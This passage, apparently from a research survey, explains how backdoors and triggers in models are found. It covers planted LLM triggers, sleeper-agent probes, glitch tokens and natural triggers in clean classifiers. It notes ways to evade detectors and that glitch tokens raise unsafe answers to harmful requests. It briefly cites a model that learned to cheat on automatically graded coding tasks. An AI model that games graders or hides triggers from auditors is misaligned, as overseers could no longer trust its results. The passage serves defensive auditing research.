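Mahmoud and colleagues also strengthened individual features while the model answered prompts without a trigger. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced one backdoor's wrong sentiment labels on 89% of prompts and another backdoor's unsafe advice on 78%. The team had not used either backdoor to choose the feature. An auditor might use this technique to reveal a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The auditor would need to repeat the test on a clean model, because a large enough change to the activations can make any model behave oddly.

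### A trigger from pre-training

Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, a fairly short round of training on a finished model. But Gaperon, a family of English and French models, acquired its triggers during pre-training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. The developers chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model continues an English text in French after the invented Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

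In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger phrase worked 98.9% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter model. It still worked at least 96% of the time with its words in four other orders, and 70% of the time with them fully reversed. Scrambling the tokens inside the words mostly stopped it from working. The few extra working versions barely help a tester guessing blindly, because the phrase is nine tokens long and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 2 × 10⁴² sequences of that length.

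The team then traced the trigger through the network. Early layers combine the three words at the position of the last token, the middle layers carry the result forward, and the final layer uses it to make French words more likely. Probes that could distinguish French text from English text classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that a defence that looked for signs of French in those layers would miss the trigger. Anthropic's probes worked because the sleeper agents happened to represent their coming misbehaviour in a way that a general question about helpfulness could reveal.

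Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model. Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only some of them controlled the behaviour. In one test, removing a set of features from the main stream of activations between layers cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Removing features that detected the trigger just as well from the attention and feed-forward parts of the same layer had almost no effect.

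To approximate a blind audit, the team also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger. The best features detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores, which account for both missed triggers and false alarms, of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for a similar German one. But the team had used triggered prompts to identify those features. Strengthening one feature made the model switch to French on 91% of ordinary prompts, though any bilingual model probably has a feature that switches its language. Antoun and colleagues concluded that tracing how the trigger causes the behaviour still required examples of the trigger.

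The experiments also included Apertus, another family of models, whose pre-training data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The trigger didn't work reliably in early tests, perhaps because there were so few poisoned examples.

### Fixed phrases and triggers based on meaning

One open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, allows a direct comparison between Microsoft's scanner and activation matching. The scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly, with a similarity of 96%. Activation matching pointed to phrases about deployment, but an auditor would still have had to guess the trigger's capital letters and vertical bars.

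Activation matching has the advantage over the scanner for triggers based on meaning, because an attacker can word every poisoned example differently and leave no repeated string for the scanner to find. The Harry Potter model's 512 texts suggest that leaked data would be a weak clue, although the researchers sampled short texts and did not run the whole scanner.

Activation matching is weakest on arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. It could not recover the triggers of two models from the SaTML contest, where a secret suffix such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" switches off safety training. The prompts that stood out were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which suggests that someone had interfered with how the models refuse harmful requests. Independently trained chat models often differ on such requests anyway, so this is weaker evidence than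 a recovered trigger.

Triggers based on meaning are also more likely to turn up in ordinary use than a random suffix, which nobody will type by chance. Many people tell chatbots about a death in the family, for example. A tester with realistic prompts may set off the romantic backdoor repeatedly without noticing, because the answers can pass for ordinary flattery. The main difficulty with such a trigger is recognising the bad behaviour, which a larger sample does not make easier.

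Some triggers depend on the whole situation a prompt describes. For example, Wang and Mannby's model inserts vulnerabilities when it is one of several AI agents. Neither tool has been tested on that model. Activation matching could reveal such a trigger only if some of the auditor's prompts described similar situations.

### Do planted backdoors resemble behaviour that models develop themselves?

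Researchers often use planted backdoors as stand-ins for a model that learns, without anyone intending it, to behave differently outside tests. The comparison seems useful because, as Microsoft points out, both malicious changes and innocent failures can produce behaviour that looks normal until a particular condition arises. Gaperon's triggers also redirect the model's existing ability to write French or German, and a model could learn to redirect its abilities without an attacker.

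Activation matching also produced signals on models without a conventional backdoor. One model had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks, and the prompts that stood out most disclosed how a program would grade the answer. However, its training had consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so the method may simply have detected the kind of task used in training. In the standard Qwen2.5 chat model, the top group of prompts concerned politically sensitive topics in China. A similar comparison between two Llama 2 models showed no such effect. The researchers say their comparison can't establish whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose.

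However, planting a backdoor involves unusually clear training examples. Kumar put the trigger in 40% of the training examples, and the Harry Potter model's training data included near misses that taught it exactly what did and did not count as the trigger. Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised examples of this kind, and a model that developed a conditional behaviour gradually might have none to leak.

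Anthropic cautions that its sleeper agents reveal little about what natural deception would look like inside a model. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) likewise suggests that simple probes may have caught the sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic. A 2024 forum post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, gives a second-hand report of a paper's claim that such probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

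A tool's failure to find a planted backdoor is more informative than its success. If it can't find a condition that researchers trained into a model with thousands of clear examples, it is unlikely to find a fainter one, whereas a tool that succeeds may be relying on traces left by the training that planted the backdoor. Planted triggers can be harder to find in one way, because an attacker may deliberately hide them, while nobody is trying to hide a trigger that arises by accident.

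The assumption that the anchor is clean could also fail for behaviour that models learn naturally. If two models learned the same conditional behaviour from similar pre-training data, their activations could match even when the trigger was present, and activation matching would not detect the behaviour.

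## Rare triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training can also give a model triggers. Researchers have found some by grouping explanations of individual predictions, some by examining weights, and others by searching clean models with tools built to find trojans.

### Grouping explanations to find hidden strategies

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The classifier was an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, almost the same as a neural network's 81.6%, so its test score did not reveal that it relied on the tag.

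The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the classifier's output among the units of each earlier layer, working backwards until every pixel has a share. On some horse pictures, most of the relevance fell on a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse images in the data set had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a picture after the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car "horse" after they added one.

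Reading such heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the team developed spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, an algorithm that looks for sets of items with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest.
4. Use the gaps between the numbers that the algorithm produces (eigenvalues) to judge whether the groups are clearly separate.
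5. Have a person look at a few examples from each group.

For horses, the analysis found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

Clustering heatmaps can reveal a strategy that an average would hide. If 95 heatmaps highlight an object and five highlight a corner, the corner barely shows in the average, but the five can still form a group. The copyright tag was common enough to find without clustering, since it was visible in the average heatmap for horses. The neural network provides a better example. It needed square images, so the software filled the borders by repeating the edge pixels, which usually put plain blue strips around aeroplanes. The network had learned to use those strips. The researchers missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes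 by hand, and found it only through clustering. Changing how the software filled the borders then strongly affected the network's output.

However, the method can only group strategies that the model uses on the available images. The data set had 9,963 images. The same number of random inputs to the 20-bit classifier would have about a 1% chance of including its trigger, and even if the trigger appeared once, its single heatmap would not form a group.

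### Tokens that training barely reached

Glitch tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", are tokens in a language model's vocabulary that rarely appear in its training data. They can cause the model to make things up, repeat itself or produce garbled text. They exist because developers build the vocabulary separately from training the model, often using a smaller collection of text. This process repeatedly merges common neighbouring fragments, so a string that is frequent in that collection gets its own token even if the model's training data hardly contains it. In the StarCoder2 models, several long tokens came from a single document that repeated a run of Latin placeholder text.

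These tokens are hard to find by searching ordinary text, because they are about as rare there as they were in the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for them in the model's weights instead. Many training methods shrink all weights slightly at each step. Training keeps restoring the embeddings of common tokens, but the embedding of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value. An unusually small embedding therefore suggests a glitch token. This test is unreliable for models that use the same embeddings for input and output, so for those Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's embedding resembled the average for tokens known to be unused.

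They then tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that would normally make a model repeat a given token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. All 24 models that they list had some:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
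| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same data they used to train the model, which probably explains its low count of glitch tokens. GPT-J reuses the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older model with different training data. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, so a string that is a trigger in one model can be harmless in another.

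To check how many glitch tokens the 2% limit missed, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 suitable tokens of another model, OLMo. They confirmed 191 glitch tokens, 175 of which were among the 993 most suspicious. Reading the weights let them find 92% of the glitch tokens with 2% of the tests. The limit probably missed far more in Qwen1.5, where over four-fifths of the tested tokens were confirmed.

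The search was also easier than most trigger searches because a glitch token is a single item from a known list, and a tester can try every item. Testing every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 2.5 billion tests.

Land and Bartolo couldn't read the weights of closed models, but some closed models share a vocabulary with open ones, so they tested OpenAI's models on glitch tokens from open models. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed to handle many of them. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* later used the weights of an open OpenAI model to draw conclusions about GPT-5's training data. One reader objected that the size of an embedding has many causes and is weak evidence without further experiments.

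### Glitch tokens in current models

*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two other detectors. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of tokens with similar embeddings, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to find tokens that make the model's next-token predictions uncertain.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one of these tasks, while Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. The newer definition is much looser, so the higher figures don't show that the problem has grown. For example, a token can fail because a model miscounts the letters of a word that it otherwise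 handles well.

Some of these failures affect ordinary use. When asked about "fortawesome", a model described a game about building forts, but it correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome". When the team tried 2,000 glitch tokens on each of five models, 70.7% of them caused an error in at least one of three practical tasks (answering a question, copying text and completing a name in code).

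Tang and colleagues' tool also replaces glitch tokens with ordinary tokens that spell the same characters, which is possible because most strings can be split into tokens in several ways. This fixed 85% of the failing tokens on average. When glitch tokens were inserted into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, and the replacement cut this to 6.1%. Since the characters stayed the same, the difference came from how they were split into tokens.

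Testing a vocabulary one token at a time can't find triggers made of several common words. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reports that the message "see the below", followed by a dash, makes Claude Opus 5 respond as if it were continuing an unfinished prompt. Tang and colleagues cite this as a glitch token, though it is a phrase of ordinary words. According to *What Claude saw below*, users shared it on Reddit, and the writer's first attempt to reproduce the effect failed.

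### Natural triggers in downloaded models

Trigger inversion also finds triggers in models that nobody has tampered with. Pham and Sun's verifier did so on a clean digit classifier, and entrants in trigger-recovery contests found many working strings that the organisers hadn't planted.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched for such triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet, using 20 known backdoor attacks as a guide to the forms a trigger could take. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

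A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made VGG16, a standard image classifier, assign the same label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. In a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of test reviews. Both triggers are about as reliable as many planted ones. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data.

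*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one early TrojAI image round had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Some of those models had to distinguish two blue octagonal traffic signs that differed only in a small central symbol, so a small patch resembling one sign's symbol could make the model misclassify the other sign.

The scanner could reduce these false alarms by searching only for small patches, but the planted triggers ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When the team allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, the scanner wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. The team's Ex-Ray tool removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms but increased the number of missed trojans by up to 30%.

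### TrojAI's studies of clean models

Reese and colleagues describe several attempts to measure natural triggers across the programme. In one, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory looked for clean test models that detectors had wrongly flagged in the first 12 rounds. They called a model a candidate for natural vulnerability if at least half the teams' best entries had flagged it. This was true of 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was 4 to 14% in nine rounds and 1 to 3% in the other three.

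Teams can agree by chance, so this count can't be taken as the number of models with real triggers. If five teams each wrongly flagged 20% of clean models at random, at least three teams would agree on about 6% of those models. But the candidates had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, and in one text round, half of them had been trained on just one of the round's 11 data sets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same traits were not candidates.

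The researchers also attacked the models of a later image round directly. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the traffic sign or in the background, and made five attempts per model for each type. Large patches often worked on both clean and trojaned models. Small patches on the sign were the most relevant because they had the same form as the planted triggers. Excluding those that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none of the small sign patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers concluded that natural vulnerabilities were weaker than planted ones and had not distorted the programme's scores.

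That conclusion is hard to extend to other models, because Tao and colleagues' small patch worked 93.8% of the time on a classifier with 1,000 possible labels. TrojAI's researchers picked one source class at random for each attack, so a wider search might have found stronger triggers. Many of their models had also been trained to resist such attacks.

A third study looked for natural conditions linked to a model's errors, rather than optimised patches. The team trained a model to recognise types of facility in satellite images and compared its error rates by location, cloud cover, month and hour. For military facilities, its accuracy was significantly different on images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on images taken at other times. The study describes a hypothetical attacker who exploits a similar weakness by building a football pitch on a military base, so that the model mistakes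 the base for a school.

The satellite comparison can suggest which conditions to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the hour itself caused the errors, because morning images may also come from different places. With enough images, even a small difference becomes statistically significant. The method works only if someone recorded the condition and each side of the comparison has at least five errors and five correct answers, which a one-in-a-million trigger would rarely provide. The researchers had not yet tested whether models with high vulnerability scores caused more false alarms.

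The programme has no comparable figures for language models, and its chapter on natural trojans in those models studies planted ones. The chapter compares a clean Gemma 2 model with two versions, one trained to become condescending on seeing the word "thick" and the other on seeing "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the model trained on that word gave it more attention than the other two models did. The authors hope that similar analysis will help with natural trojans, but they did not measure how common those are or how often they cause false alarms.

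### Planted, or merely possible to trigger?

When a detector flags a clean model, it may have found a real weakness. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the user wanted to know. Suppose a scanner flags every trojaned model, plus the 40% of clean models with natural triggers in the early TrojAI round. Its false alarm rate is 40% if the user wanted to know whether someone planted a trigger, but zero if the user wanted to know whether someone can trigger the model, because the extra flags are then correct.

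Liu and colleagues argue for distinguishing natural triggers from planted ones. A supplier shouldn't be blamed for a weakness that arises because two classes look alike, and a buyer may reasonably keep using such a model with care, but should reject one that somebody has sabotaged. Tao and colleagues stress that an attacker can exploit either kind, and doesn't need access to the training data if the trigger is natural.

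The two teams also differ on how hard natural backdoors are to remove. Liu and colleagues found them harder to remove than planted ones, since a natural backdoor may reflect a real similarity between classes. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

All 56 of Tao's models had at least one natural backdoor, so none of them counts as clean if the only test is whether a model can be triggered. That makes it impossible to calculate ROC-AUC, which compares flawed models with clean ones. A useful test therefore needs a maximum trigger size, a minimum success rate and a defined set of inputs. With a threshold of 80% success for small patches on the sign, no clean model failed under TrojAI's attacks. A lower threshold or a wider choice of patches could change that result.

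To flag only planted triggers, Ex-Ray dismisses a patch made of the target class's normal features, so an attacker could try to evade it by building a trigger from those features. When a detector is scored only on how well it identifies planted triggers, dismissing natural ones improves its score but also leaves working triggers in the models it passes.

Triggers also differ in how likely they are to appear by accident. An optimised patch is unlikely to appear by chance, so it is mainly useful to an attacker, but a copyright tag or a token like "fortawesome" can turn up in ordinary use and cause errors.

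The training data can help show where a trigger came from. Land and Bartolo could trace StarCoder2's odd tokens to a single document because its developers had published the data behind its vocabulary. A buyer with only the finished model usually can't trace a trigger this way, but can still test a suspected one by running the model with and without it.
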